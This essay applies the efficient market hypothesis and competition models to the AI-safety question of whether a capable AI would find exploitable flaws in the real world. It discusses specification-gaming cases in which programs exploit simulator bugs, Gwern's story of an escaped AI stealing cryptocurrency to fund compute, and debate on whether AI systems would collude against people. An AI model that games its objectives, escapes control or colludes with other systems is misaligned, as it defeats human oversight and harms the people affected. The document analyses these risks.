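# Efficient Markets and the Scarcity of Exploitable Flaws Under Competition

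## What efficient markets have to do with simulator bugs

The efficient market hypothesis is the claim in financial economics that the prices of shares, bonds and other traded assets already reflect the available information about their value, so nobody can use that information to earn unusual profits. The usual explanation is that many traders compete to find wrong prices, and each trader who finds one helps correct it by trading on it.

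Programs that learn inside a simulator often succeed by exploiting an error in the simulator instead of doing the task. This raises the worry in AI safety that a capable AI system would find exploitable flaws in the real world too. One reply is that people have already searched the real world for such flaws, and have searched financial markets about as hard as anything.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand accounts, describes a typical simulator case from 1997. The engineer Robert Feldt was trying to produce software that would stop aircraft landing on a carrier. The aircraft's hook catches a cable, and the software sets the pressure on two drums that hold the cable back. Feldt used an evolutionary algorithm, which scores a population of candidate programs and randomly varies the best of them, generation after generation.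 He expected a long wait, but near-perfect programs appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. The simulator stored the braking force as a number of limited size, and a force too large to store rolled over to zero. Zero force meant no stress on the aircraft, cable or pilot, so it earned a perfect score. The winning programs therefore braked with enormous force, which would be about the worst way to stop a real aircraft.

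The overflow was an exploitable flaw, a feature of a system that lets someone gain in a way its designers or other users did not intend. Fixing one such flaw may leave others. Lehman and colleagues also describe physicists who searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms and got one in which all the atoms sat on the same point. The physicists patched their energy model, ran the search again, and got excellent results that broke a different physical law. They then gave up the collaboration.

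### The objection that reality has no bugs

Physics does not overflow, so an AI system that brakes a real aircraft has to deal with the real force. In *Specification gaming*, an essay from the AI company DeepMind, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) respond to the objection that such cases are irrelevant to the real world, "where there are no simulator bugs". They answer that the underlying problem is the designer's false assumption about how the environment works, which the program exploits, and that designers make assumptions about real systems too. Their example is a program that manages road traffic, whose designer assumes, probably without ever thinking about it, that the routing infrastructure has no software bugs or security holes.

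In another case that Lehman and colleagues collected, Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a real reconfigurable chip to distinguish two signal frequencies. The circuit worked only at the temperature of the laboratory, and it relied on manufacturing quirks of that particular chip. When Thompson switched off components with no connection to the main circuit, performance dropped, apparently because the circuit had been using subtle electromagnetic coupling. The result contradicted the assumption that disconnected parts do nothing, but it broke no law of physics and involved no simulator.

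The objection still partly holds for physical machinery. Interconnects' *Setting ourselves up for exploitation* points out that motors and limbs respond orders of magnitude more slowly than electronics, which rules out some of the wildest exploits when a robot leaves the simulator. No such gap exists in email, banking and scheduling, where the program's digital environment is the real one, and the essay treats exploits there as something to expect. The same reasoning clearly applies to electronic markets.

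There is also a mathematical version of the reply. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) considers an agent that plans with a model T of how its actions change the world, while the world in fact follows T′. Call a complete way of behaving a policy π, and let J(π) be the total reward the agent can expect from it, with later rewards counting for less. The two are exploitable if there are policies π and π′ such that

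J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π).

So π earns more in the model and π′ earns more in reality, just as violent braking beat gentle braking only in Feldt's simulator. The paper proves that over the set of all policies, including those that change with time, a model either orders the policies exactly as reality does or reverses at least one pair, except in the trivial case where every policy earns the same. A model therefore can't blur some real distinctions, such as by treating a good policy and a slightly better one as equal, without also getting some pair backwards. A similar result holds for many smaller but still continuous sets of policies. Under a relaxed definition, however, the agent can avoid exploitation by planning only a limited distance ahead.

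This result proves that a reversed pair exists, but not that an agent could find it or gain much from it in practice. The pair may differ by a millionth of the reward, and an agent might need an astronomical search to find it. No theorem of this sort can settle how many flaws of a useful size remain in a real system, or how hard they are to find. Those are empirical questions, and there are decades of market data on them. The paper lists arbitrage in financial markets and speedrunning, the sport of finishing a video game as fast as possible, among the cases where somebody gains from a poor approximation.

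A system can still have undiscovered flaws after people have used it for a long time. A team at the University of Freiburg used an evolutionary algorithm to play the old Atari game Q\*bert, and it found a sequence of moves that made the platforms blink and the score climb rapidly. According to Lehman and colleagues, this raised the best known score from around 24,000 to nearly a million, and the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know of the bug even after decades of play. The trick was hard to reproduce. *Back to Basics* (2018), the team's own paper, reports that 22 of 30 test runs with the same trained network ended with a low score. Traders, however, have far more to gain from hunting for wrong prices than Q\*bert players had from hunting for bugs.

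### What the hypothesis claims

Arbitrage means buying something where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive, which pushes the two prices together. Short selling lets a trader act on a price that is too high without owning the asset. The trader borrows a share, sells it, and hopes to buy it back for less before returning it. The economist John Cochrane writes in Chicago Booth's *Eugene Fama efficient markets and the Nobel Prize* that if a signal shows a share will be worth more than its price, competing traders buy it and bid the price up until it fully reflects the signal. Short sellers likewise push down prices that are too high. All these traders are searchers, meaning people, firms or programs that look for exploitable flaws, and they correct prices as a by-product of their search.

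The standard statement comes from Fama (1970), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, a review of the evidence up to that time. Fama calls a market efficient if its prices "fully reflect" available information, and then observes that this is too vague to test. To sharpen it, let Φ be a particular body of information and let r be the return that investors require for holding a share, given its risk. If today's price is p, tomorrow's price should on average be (1 + r)p. Write x for the amount by which tomorrow's actual price differs from that. The market is efficient with respect to Φ if

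E(x | Φ) = 0,

that is, if nothing in Φ helps to predict the difference. Suppose a share costs 100 and its risk warrants a return of 0.04 per cent a day. Tomorrow's price should average 100.04. If anything in Φ indicates an average of 101, the market is inefficient with respect to Φ. A trading rule that uses only Φ, however elaborate, just decides how much to stake on each x, so its expected profit above the required return is zero as well.

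The forms of the hypothesis differ in what Φ contains. In the weak form, Φ contains only past prices, so studying charts should not pay. The semi-strong form adds everything obviously public, such as earnings announcements. The strong form includes all information, even what only a few people know.

Fama's evidence for the weak form included tests of filter rules, which buy a share after it has risen by a set percentage and sell it after it has fallen by a set percentage. Very small filters beat simply holding the share, but they traded so often that even the lowest commissions, those paid by traders on the exchange floor, would have exceeded the profit. The pattern was real and predictable but inexploitable, meaning that it offered no profit to those who saw it. Fama did not count it as a reason to reject the hypothesis. Two decades later, Fama (1991) made this reasoning explicit in *Efficient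 Capital Markets: II*, arguing that the extreme version of the hypothesis is surely false because information and trading cost money. In the sensible version, prices reflect information up to the point where acting on more of it would cost more than it earned.

The best early test of the strong form was Michael Jensen's study of 115 mutual funds over 1955–64, which Fama's 1970 review reports at length. Jensen compared each fund with a mix of the market index and a riskless asset carrying the same risk. After all fees, 89 of the 115 funds did worse than the mix, and the average investor ended the decade with about 15 per cent less than the mix would have provided. With the funds' expenses and estimated commissions added back, the average difference was 0.09 per cent, so the managers' skill and contacts had gained them almost nothing on average. Fama knew of two groups with profitable private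 information, company insiders and the specialists who ran trading on the New York Stock Exchange floor, and he regarded the strong form as a benchmark rather than a description of real markets.

An efficient market need not be fair, wise or stable. It can ruin people who did nothing foolish, and its prices can look absurd a year later, once new information has arrived. A crash that nobody could have predicted does not refute the efficient market hypothesis, but in Cochrane's account, steady profit without risk would. Cochrane recalls telling a reporter that markets were pretty efficient and then being quoted as saying they were "self-regulating", which is a different claim.

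### Why a wrong price is hard to prove

The definition above doesn't specify how to find the required return r, which creates a serious difficulty for anyone testing efficiency. Institutional Investor's *The Great Divide over Market Efficiency* gives the example of a company that has just beaten its earnings target by a wide margin. Without a model of how prices ought to respond, we can't say whether its share price should double or triple, so no response counts as wrong. Every test of efficiency therefore tests both the market and the model of risk. Economists call this the joint hypothesis problem, and Fama concluded in 1991 that "market efficiency per se is not testable".

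Suppose that shares in small companies return 12 per cent a year when the standard model of risk predicts 9. A gap like this, which the model does not explain, is called an anomaly. Traders may have overlooked a chance to earn three extra percentage points without extra risk. Or small companies may carry a risk that the model omits, such as a tendency to fail together in recessions, and the extra return compensates investors for bearing it. A program that bought these shares could appear to beat the market for years under either explanation, but under the second it would eventually suffer the losses that the extra return compensates for. The pattern may also be an accident, since anyone who tests enough patterns on the same data will find some that fit.

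The research that Fama reviewed in 1991 shows how hard it is to tell from returns whether investors are making mistakes. He and Kenneth French had found that over three to five years gains on broad groups of shares tended to reverse, with correlations between successive returns of around −0.25 to −0.4. When they dropped the years 1926–40 from the sample, the strong reversal disappeared. Even a solid reversal would not have shown whether investors were getting carried away or reasonably demanding higher returns in some periods than in others, because both produce the same pattern. Fama leaned towards the reasonable explanation for the predictability he saw, but he admitted that the tests had not established it and probably could not.

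The problem weakens the arguments on both sides, because a badly wrong price can pass the tests too. Robert Shiller and Lawrence Summers described markets in which prices wander far from true value and return slowly. Suppose a share is worth 100, trades at 130, and on average closes one per cent of the gap each day. The expected fall tomorrow is 0.30, which ordinary daily movements would easily hide. Tests on daily returns would detect almost nothing, even though the price was 30 per cent too high.

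Feldt could check his simulator's force calculation against physics, but no one can look up the correct price of a share. Evidence on quick or nearly riskless profits therefore deserves more weight than evidence on long-run returns, because any plausible reward for risk over a day or a second is tiny, and it hardly matters which model is used to estimate it. Fama made a similar case for event studies, which measure how prices react to a particular announcement. He thought they gave the most direct evidence on efficiency, and that this evidence mostly favoured it.

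### What counts as a flaw in a market

So far, "flaw" has meant a mispricing, which is a price that differs predictably from what the available information supports. The efficient market hypothesis is only about this kind of flaw, and it isn't obvious that simulators have flaws of the same kind.

Fama's 1970 review describes New York specialists who could see the unfilled limit orders in a share, which are other people's standing instructions to buy or sell at a stated price or better. The evidence suggested that specialists used this private information to make trading profits. They would have profited even if prices accurately reflected what everyone else knew, because the flaw was in how the exchange had organised trading. Feldt's overflow is much more like this rule flaw than like an undervalued share.

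A market as a whole can also be fragile, working on ordinary days but breaking under a particular pressure. In a flash crash, for example, prices collapse and recover within minutes without news that explains it. The hypothesis allows for this, as long as nobody can predict the break.

These flaws need separate treatment because the argument from competition depends on traders removing a flaw by using it, as when buying an underpriced share raises its price. A specialist who traded on the order book did not give anyone else access to it; only the exchange could do that. Fragility may be nobody's responsibility to repair, and whoever notices it might earn more from the breakdown than from a warning. Good evidence that prices are hard to beat would therefore leave much of the worry about simulators unanswered, unless someone shows that competition also removes flaws in rules and whole systems.

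Fama wrote in 1970 that disagreement among investors does not make a market inefficient unless some of them can consistently evaluate the available information more accurately than prices reflect it. The fund managers Jensen studied from 1955–64 could not. But prices might contain no errors that those managers could predict and still contain many that a more capable searcher could, a possibility that economists and AI researchers have discussed as relative efficiency. The question is whether competition among searchers makes exploitable flaws scarce, and whether they would also be scarce for a more capable searcher.

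## The view that competition leaves few loopholes

Stories in which a single AI system seizes power usually depend on the system finding loopholes, or exploitable flaws, that nobody else has found. In *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World*, a 2022 short story by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, a program escapes from the company that trained it and needs money for computing power. It picks a new cryptocurrency worth a few billion dollars and finds an arithmetic error in the transaction-checking code that lets it create extra coins without anyone noticing. By the next day it has sold the coins, and it spends several hundred million dollars on rented computers.

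A critic went through the story line by line on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the debate about AI risk, and accused Gwern of a "single actor world" mistake. The critic argued that if a general-purpose model can discover new ways to break into computers, thousands of models built for that purpose must have discovered them long ago, so the vulnerable machines are already infected or patched. As everyday evidence, the critic pointed to botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. The internet is full of insecure machines, but a curious programmer can't easily assemble a botnet because people with more time and skill have taken the easy machines, and a newcomer has to compete with a thousand such people for the rest.

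The critic made the same argument about persuasion. If a program could come close to controlling minds over the internet, the world's largest companies would have built one by now, since they have the money, the data and the incentive. People also adapt to attempts to persuade them, by distrusting what they read or leaving the platform. On this view, defenders learn from each attack, and the danger grows gradually.

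Gwern partly anticipates the criticism in the story. The cryptocurrency is new and few people have examined it. Its designers planted the error so that they could rob their users later, but the program exploits it first. So a rival already knew about the flaw, as the critic would predict, but it was still there because the rival was waiting to use it. Human traders also work out what is wrong remarkably fast, though by then the program has cashed out. The critic's argument is much stronger against a program that tries to get rich by trading the shares of large companies, which thousands of professionals study every day.

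### Hotz on markets and games

The programmer George Hotz, whose company makes driver-assistance software, applied the argument to financial markets in 2023. He asked why self-play, the method by which programs became better than any human at Go and chess, shouldn't work as well in the real world. He answered that people at every hedge fund are already trying to become billionaires quickly by training huge models on historical share prices and betting borrowed money on the predictions, and most of them have not succeeded.

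Hotz explained the difference between Go and markets by where the opponent is. A Go board is too small to contain a computer, so the opponent's computer is outside the game, and a program can learn everything about the game without modeling any computer. In a market, the other traders' computers help to set the prices. A model that predicts prices has to predict those computers, and they may be trying to predict the model. Hotz concluded that the strategy dominates only for someone with "more compute than the whole market itself". He expected nobody to reach that position, because computing power is spread among many owners, even if very unequally.

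He allowed one exception. His argument would fail if a single group found a trick that made its computing 10²⁰ times more efficient. He thought this never happens in practice, since nobody has a steam engine that much better than everyone else's, and useful tricks get harder to find as the easy ones run out. He also opposed legal caps on the size of AI training runs, because one group that broke a cap could become dominant if everyone else obeyed it.

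Hotz's threshold is probably much too high. Nine firms that run the same program on the same data have nine times the computing power of one firm, but they find nothing extra. A trader also only has to predict one error in one price better than the people who trade that share, rather than predict everybody. The New York specialists in Fama's 1970 review seem to have profited just by seeing orders that others could not. Hotz's contrast with Go still explains why practice in a simulator would help less in a market. The rules of Go stay the same while a program learns them, whereas traders change what they do once somebody starts taking their money.

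### The premises

In its strongest form, the argument runs as follows.

1. A flaw worth exploiting pays whoever finds it. (True more or less by definition.)
2. Many searchers are free to look for the flaw and act on it, and they have had time to do so. (Empirical.)
3. No searcher is far more capable than all the others, so whatever one can find, others can find too. (Empirical.)
4. Searchers who find the same flaw compete for it and do not hold back together. (Empirical.)
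5. Using the flaw makes it smaller. (Empirical, though in a market it largely follows from how prices form.)
6. Therefore a newcomer, even a slightly better one, will find few flaws that are still worth much. (Follows from the others.)

The argument concerns the flaws that remain after a long search, so it allows for many enormous flaws in the past. It doesn't require wise people or well-designed systems. Its empirical premises can hold in one place and fail in another. Feldt's aircraft simulator met almost none of them. Feldt was the only person searching it, and when a program exploited the overflow, that did not make the overflow any smaller.

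### How rivals shrink a price gap

A textbook example with invented numbers shows how competition works in a market. It adapts a model that the French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot published in 1838, in which firms choose how much to sell, knowing that selling more lowers the price.

Suppose the same share is cheaper on one exchange than on another, and call the gap between the two prices G. Each share that a trader buys on the cheap exchange and sells on the dear one narrows the gap by a small amount λ. To keep things simple, everyone trades at the same moment and earns whatever gap remains after all the trades. A trader who is alone and trades q shares then earns

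q(G − λq).

A larger q means a profit on more shares but a smaller profit on each. The best choice is q = G/(2λ), which leaves a gap of G/2. With G = 10 cents and λ = 0.001 cents a share, the trader deals in 5,000 shares, earns 5 cents on each, and makes $250. Half the mispricing remains because only this trader can correct it, and trading more would reduce the total profit.

Now let n traders see the gap, each choosing the best quantity given what the others trade. If the others trade Q shares altogether, the best reply is q = (G − λQ)/(2λ). Since all the traders are alike, Q = (n − 1)q, and solving for q gives G/((n + 1)λ) shares each. The gap that remains is

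G/(n + 1).

| Traders | Shares each | Gap left | Profit each | Profit of all together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 5 cents | $250 | $250 |
| 3 | 2,500 | 2.5 cents | $62.50 | $187.50 |
| 9 | 1,000 | 1 cent | $10 | $90 |
| 99 | 100 | 0.1 cents | $0.10 | $9.90 |

These traders correct the price without wanting to. Each would rather have the whole gap, but holding back leaves more for the others, so nine traders together close 9 cents of the gap, while a single trader closed 5. With ninety-nine traders, each earns ten cents, and most would stay away if looking for the gap cost them anything.

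No trader, however rich or clever, can make more than G²/(4λ), or $250, from this gap, and that includes a very capable AI. One LessWrong commenter guessed that an advanced AI could make 2 per cent a day by anticipating other traders, and another replied that this was believable for a small account but much harder at scale. At 2 per cent a day, $1 million would grow to about $141 million in a year of 250 trading days and to about $20 billion in two years. Well before then, the AI's own orders would move the prices it was trying to exploit. To make $1 billion from gaps like the one above, it would need four million of them, each with no rival present.

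### Using a flaw repairs it

The mechanism depends on λ, the small repair that each trade makes without help from a regulator or engineer. In *Markets are Anti-Inductive*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009) described the consequence for anyone who tries to learn from past prices. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads nine times in a row, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of another head at 10/11. Yudkowsky wrote that if the coin behaved like a market and everyone had seen the nine heads, the odds would by now be back to about fifty-fifty.

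He meant the coin as a joke about what physics would be like if it worked like finance, but a commenter supplied a version that is literally correct. In it, a contract pays $1 if the next flip is heads, which has about a 91% chance. Competing buyers would push the price to about 91 cents, so buying the contract would earn nothing on average even though heads is very likely. Traders can similarly know a lot about what will happen to a company without knowing anything that helps them profit from its shares.

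Another commenter pointed out that a widely known pattern survives if nobody gains from trading against it. For example, two shares of Google stock sell for nearly the same price, and will continue to however many people know this, because nobody can make money by driving the prices apart.

Yudkowsky gives an example in which investors exploit a pattern until it disappears and make the market more fragile in the process. Suppose two shares tend to move in opposite directions. A fund that holds both has steadier returns, so many fund managers borrow money to buy both, and both prices rise. When prices eventually slip and lenders want their money back, the funds have to sell both shares at once, and the two fall together.

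Where λ is zero, competition among users doesn't reduce the gain from a flaw. Every trader in the example would earn the full 10 cents on every share, however many traders there were. Many simulator bugs are like this. A Q\*bert player who learns the blinking-platform trick leaves it just as useful to the next player. More searchers make such a flaw more likely to be discovered, but somebody then has to decide to fix it, and people disagree about how reliably this happens in software.

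Yudkowsky himself doubts that flaws are repaired in time outside markets. He raised this doubt in response to a more recent form of the competition argument from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025) criticizes AI 2027, a scenario in which one company's AI systems outgrow human control within a few years. He objects that the scenario lets the leading AI gain almost godlike powers while everyone else's economic and defensive capabilities stay roughly where they were. He adds that his arguments become stronger the longer advanced AI takes to arrive.

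In the LessWrong discussion *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, Yudkowsky responded to the general hope that defensive AI will stay ahead, though he said he had not yet read Buterin's version. He asked where he could find an AI that talks people out of the delusions some users develop while talking to chatbots, and why nobody had built it before the problem appeared. He also noted that even Covid-19 did not lead governments to shut down gain-of-function research, which alters viruses in ways that may make them more dangerous.

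The two examples illustrate an incentive that markets have and many other systems lack. A trader who closes a price gap keeps the profit, while someone who builds a defence against a future harm has to find a customer who is already worried about it. Two examples are too few to establish how often defences come late.

### Whether rivals would hold back

If the nine traders agreed to trade as a single trader would, each would trade about 556 shares, the gap would stay at 5 cents, and each would earn about $28 instead of $10. The agreement is fragile, because a trader who breaks it while the other eight keep to it can trade about 2,780 shares and earn about $77. Once all nine reason this way, they are back to earning $10 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by defecting although all would do better if they cooperated.

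Hotz's argument relies on AI systems continuing to defect against one another. *Summary of and thoughts on the Hotz Yudkowsky debate* recounts his 90-minute debate with Yudkowsky, in which he asserted that AI systems could never provably cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. They would therefore betray one another forever, which he regarded as good news. Yudkowsky replied that very capable systems would have strong reasons to find a way to cooperate and would be clever enough to succeed.

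Readers of the summary argued over whether programs already have a way to secure cooperation. Theorists have described programs that read each other's code and cooperate if they can prove that the other will too. One commenter objected that a program can't be sure the code it was shown is the code its rival actually runs. That is a serious practical obstacle, and cooperation based on proof may remain theoretical. But this isn't enough for Hotz's argument. Even without proof, traders who meet every day could keep an agreement because each expects the others to retaliate if it cheats. In AI 2027, the most capable AI systems are allied with one another, and one of Buterin's critics pointed out that people would then be relying on members of the alliance to build their defences.

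### Whether the rivals are close in ability

The LessWrong critic assumed that specialised searchers would find a flaw before a general-purpose system did. A commenter called this an open question and cited GPT-2, a 2019 language model that beat purpose-built programs at many language tasks. The critic answered that of two models of the same size, the one trained only to find exploits would find more of them. The commenter agreed, but doubted that the sizes would be equal. A company can spread the cost of a general system over many uses, whereas the developer of a specialised exploit-finder has to recover its training cost from exploits alone. The first very capable general system might therefore be far larger than any specialised one, and better at finding exploits.

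The critic also expected differences in ability to be small because extra intelligence often helps very little. Astronomers removed the small error in their predictions of Mercury's orbit with a new theory of space and time, after centuries of observation, rather than by getting slightly better at calculus. But many very able people had known about the error for decades and failed to explain it before one person's theory did. If progress comes in jumps like that, a searcher who makes the jump first may be well ahead of everyone else for a while.

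The same commenter thought financial markets might be efficient enough that an AI system would quickly give up on making much money there, or that a system with new abilities might earn as much as the whole finance industry does now. The commenter called it "pretty strategically relevant" which of these is true. For example, almost everything Gwern's program does after its escape depends on money it got quickly and anonymously. If markets offer no such money, a program in that position would have to steal it or earn it more slowly, though it might still earn a great deal. Another LessWrong commenter thought the most lucrative use of a powerful AI would be to start a company around a new product, which requires no mispricing.

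In the worked example, n counts only the traders who can see the gap. Nine experienced firms may compete one gap down to a cent while a tenth trader sees another gap that they cannot see. The tenth trader faces no competition there, so it earns $250 and does best by leaving half the gap open. The other nine could search that price thoroughly and truthfully report that they had found nothing wrong with it.

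## The view that a market is efficient only relative to those who search it

An economist who tested that price with the nine traders' own methods would agree with them. Some writers on AI therefore treat efficiency as a relation between a market and whoever examines it. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, calls an agent efficient relative to you, within some domain, if it never makes a real error that you can systematically predict.

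The entry gives the example of a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any person, estimating the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. The estimate will be wrong, but you can't predict in which direction. If you had reason to think it would be 10 per cent too high, the superintelligence could follow the same reasoning and correct for it. Arbital considers the share prices of the largest American companies efficient in this sense for ordinary people. Someone who claims to reliably predict 10 per cent moves in those prices a month ahead is mistaken.

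*Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses chess to show that efficiency depends on the observer. When the former world champion Magnus Carlsen makes a move that looks like a blunder, a casual player should assume that the move is good and look again at the board. The chess program Stockfish, however, can find real mistakes in Carlsen's play. Carlsen is therefore efficient relative to the casual player but not relative to Stockfish. Yudkowsky thinks share prices may likewise contain errors that a superintelligence could predict, even if ordinary investors and most fund managers could not.

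The supplement also mentions friends who made good money by seeing earlier than most traders how Covid lockdowns would affect share prices. This is only weak evidence that outsiders can sometimes beat a heavily searched market, because friends who guessed wrong would be less likely to be mentioned.

### Better information and better rules

Fama's definition already makes efficiency relative to a body of information, Φ. It says nothing about how well a trader can use that information. As before, let x be the difference between tomorrow's actual price and the price that would give investors their required return. The condition E(x | Φ) = 0 is the same as requiring that

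E(x · s(Φ)) = 0

for every rule s that turns the information into a stake. No real trader can try every rule. Let S be the set of rules that one particular searcher is able to find and carry out. The market is efficient relative to that searcher if the equation holds for every rule in S. A more capable searcher has a larger S, so the same market can pass for one searcher and fail for the other.

For example, suppose a pension fund uses a complicated formula based on published weather data to choose the days when it sells shares, and the price dips on those days. All the information is public. To traders who can't work out the formula, the dips look random, and every test they know how to run supports the efficient market hypothesis. A trader who works it out can sell short the day before each dip. Fama's semi-strong form of the hypothesis is false in this market, but only that trader can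 tell.

A searcher may also have more information than everyone else. In the LessWrong discussion of how much an AI could earn from trading, one commenter argued that the hypothesis covers only the opportunities that current tools can exploit. The commenter imagined a system that could use the data of an intelligence agency or a large internet company to work out who was in a drug trial and how they were doing. This would be private information, so the system's profits would contradict only the strong form of the hypothesis, which Fama never took to be literally true.

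Another commenter replied that the system's own buying would soon use up the cheap shares. The answer was that a system able to add computing power at will could keep investigating other companies. Other traders would struggle to copy its methods, so it would keep its advantage until they left the market. Both arguments are right but incomplete. Any buyer can profit only so much from each mispricing, but that doesn't limit how many mispricings the buyer can find.

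None of this shows that such errors exist. Someone who plays tic-tac-toe perfectly will never lose, even to a superintelligence, because perfect play leaves nothing to exploit. Prices could in principle be free of exploitable errors too, but there is an economic argument that they can't be as long as finding errors costs money.

### Why some mispricing has to remain

In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), Grossman and Stiglitz pointed out that prices cannot be perfectly efficient if research costs money. If prices already reflected everything research could discover, a trader who did no research would do just as well, so nobody would pay for it. But if nobody did research, prices would reflect none of that information, and the first trader to pay for research would profit. Neither situation can last, so prices have to settle in between, at what Grossman and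 Stiglitz call "an equilibrium degree of disequilibrium", where enough mispricing remains to compensate the people who look for it.

Their model has a safe asset and a risky one that pays u = θ + ε. A trader can pay c to learn θ, but nobody can learn ε. Traders who know that θ is high buy more of the risky asset, which raises its price. The other traders see only the price, but they know from experience how prices relate to later payoffs, so they treat a high price as a sign of a high θ.

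The sign is unreliable because the asset's supply also varies at random, and uninformed traders can't observe it. A high price may mean that informed traders have good news, or just that the asset is scarce today. Grossman and Stiglitz call this random variation noise. From the price, uninformed traders can therefore infer only θ plus a random error. If twice as many traders pay to learn θ, the typical error halves, because more of the buying and selling reflects θ.

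Paying for research thus becomes less attractive as more people do it, since the price gives away more of what they learn. Traders stop switching when those who pay and those who don't are equally well off. With a standard formula for how much people dislike risk, in which a larger a means a stronger dislike, this happens when

e^(ac) · √(Var(u | θ) / Var(u | P)) = 1.

Var(u | θ) is the uncertainty about the payoff for someone who knows θ, and Var(u | P) is the uncertainty for someone who sees only the price. The square root is smaller when research removes more uncertainty. The factor e^(ac) is larger when research costs more. If the price revealed θ completely, the two variances would be equal and the left side would be greater than one, which in this model means that research leaves the trader worse off.

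The condition also determines how much prices reveal. Let ρ² be the share of the variation in θ that can be read from the price, and let k = Var(θ)/Var(ε), which measures how much of the payoff research can predict. Then

1 − ρ² = (e^(2ac) − 1)/k.

The left side is the share of the variation in θ that stays hidden. If half the variation in the payoff is learnable, so that k = 1, and ac = 0.05, that share is about 10.5 per cent. If the cost of research halves, it falls to about 5.1 per cent. Prices also reveal more if research predicts more of the payoff or if traders are less afraid of risk, because informed traders then bet more heavily on what they know.

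The amount of noise doesn't appear in this equation. Extra noise hides more of θ at first, but this makes research more profitable, so more traders pay for it. Grossman and Stiglitz show that the two effects cancel exactly. With no noise, however, the market has no equilibrium whenever research is cheap enough for a first trader to buy it, because the price would reveal everything that trader learned. Trading also approaches zero as noise does, because people with nearly the same beliefs have little reason to trade.

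Grossman and Stiglitz proved these results only for their particular example, and they say they could not prove the general versions. The breakdown without noise also depends on each trader ignoring their own effect on the price. In the earlier price-gap example, which has no randomness, a lone trader deliberately leaves half the gap open and makes a profit, so a market without noise need not break down. The simpler point, that traders stop paying for search once it is unprofitable, doesn't depend on these details, and Fama accepts it in his 1991 version of the hypothesis.

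The remaining mispricing also offers ordinary searchers no net advantage, because the informed traders in the model are no better off than everyone else after paying for their research. A newcomer with the same costs and abilities could find real errors in such a market and still have no reason to enter.

### What cheaper search would uncover

The price-gap example shows how much mispricing should be left. In it, n traders exploit a price gap G between two exchanges, each share traded narrows the gap by λ, and each trader earns G²/(λ(n + 1)²). Suppose now that each trader has to pay c to find the gap. Traders keep arriving until the profit has fallen to c, and the gap left over is then

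√(λc).

The remaining gap does not depend on G, for much the same reason that noise drops out of the model above. A bigger gap attracts more traders, who close it to the same point. A lone trader can earn at most G²/(4λ) from a gap, so nobody looks for a gap smaller than 2√(λc).

With λ = 0.001 cents a share, as before, trading leaves a gap of 1 cent when a search costs $10, and nobody trades on gaps below 2 cents. If a search costs 10 cents, the remaining gap falls to 0.1 cents and the threshold for trading falls to 0.2 cents.

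| Gap at the start | Traders at $10 a search | Gap left | Traders at 10 cents a search | Gap left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 cents | 0 | 0.5 cents | 4 | 0.1 cents |
| 1.5 cents | 0 | 1.5 cents | 14 | 0.1 cents |
| 10 cents | 9 | 1 cent | 99 | 0.1 cents |
| 50 cents | 49 | 1 cent | 499 | 0.1 cents |

When a search costs $10, an error that started at 1.5 cents ends up larger than one that started at 50 cents. The small error survives because searching for it was never worthwhile, not because it was hard to spot.

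If search becomes cheaper for everyone, prices become more accurate but no trader makes a profit. Ninety-nine traders each spend 10 cents to earn 10 cents. A trader does profit if search becomes cheaper for it alone. Suppose nine traders who pay $10 a search are working on the 10-cent gap when a tenth arrives who pays 10 cents. Each of the ten earns about $8.26, so the nine are losing money. One of them leaves, and the newcomer then makes $10 from a search that cost it 10 cents. It also has all the gaps between 0.2 and 2 cents to itself.

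Even so, a newcomer whose only advantage is a lower search cost can earn from each gap roughly what its rivals would have to spend to find it. If that is $10, a gap that nobody else searches for is worth at most $10, or else someone would have paid to look for it. On the gaps that others do work on, the newcomer's advantage is also roughly the $10 they spend. It would need something like 100 million gaps to make $1 billion.

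This limit disappears if the others could not find the flaw at any price. The 10-cent gap would then be worth $250 to the one trader who could see it, and larger gaps would be worth far more. Whether a capable AI system would find large exploitable flaws therefore depends mostly on whether it can see things that human firms can't, however much they spend. If it just does the same research for less money, it should find a great many small flaws.

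The example assumes that every search succeeds. If only one $10 search in a hundred finds a gap, each find costs $1,000. The gap left is then 10 cents, and gaps of up to 20 cents go untouched. Knowing better where to look can change these figures as much as having cheaper computers. If one search in ten succeeded, the cost of each find would fall to $100 and the gap left to about 3 cents.

Jensen's study of mutual funds fits this theory poorly. If searchers earn just enough to cover their costs, the funds should have beaten the market before expenses by about the amount of those expenses. Instead they gained almost nothing over the market even before expenses, so their customers paid for research that brought them no return on average. Perhaps the reward for research went to people with better information, such as the company insiders and exchange specialists whom Fama discussed, while the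 funds' customers overpaid. Both models assume that all searchers have the same costs and abilities, which was clearly untrue in 1955–64.

### Errors that nobody can predict

In the Grossman–Stiglitz model, traders cannot learn ε, the unobservable part of a risky asset's return, however much they spend. A more capable searcher might learn part of what everyone else takes to be ε, but some of it may be unpredictable for any searcher. If most of the remaining movement in prices is unpredictable in this way, markets could be nearly as efficient relative to a superintelligence as they are relative to people.

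*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) gives a physical reason to expect limits like this. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially. Weather forecasts are fairly good for a few days, but after about ten days detailed simulations do worse than the historical average for the place and season. If errors double every day, measuring today's weather a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten days. Some uncertainty at the scale of atoms is unavoidable, and in a chaotic system it can grow until it affects things people care about, however intelligent the forecaster is.

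Heninger and Johnson discuss the weather and the brain, not markets, but harvests depend on the weather and prices depend on what traders decide. They report that single neurons and small neural networks in the brain can behave chaotically, and they think chaos probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour inherently unpredictable. They don't claim to have settled how chaotic the brain is as a whole. It seems safe to assume that nobody could forecast next year's share prices in detail. That assumption is much less safe for the next few minutes, because small uncertainties have little time to grow.

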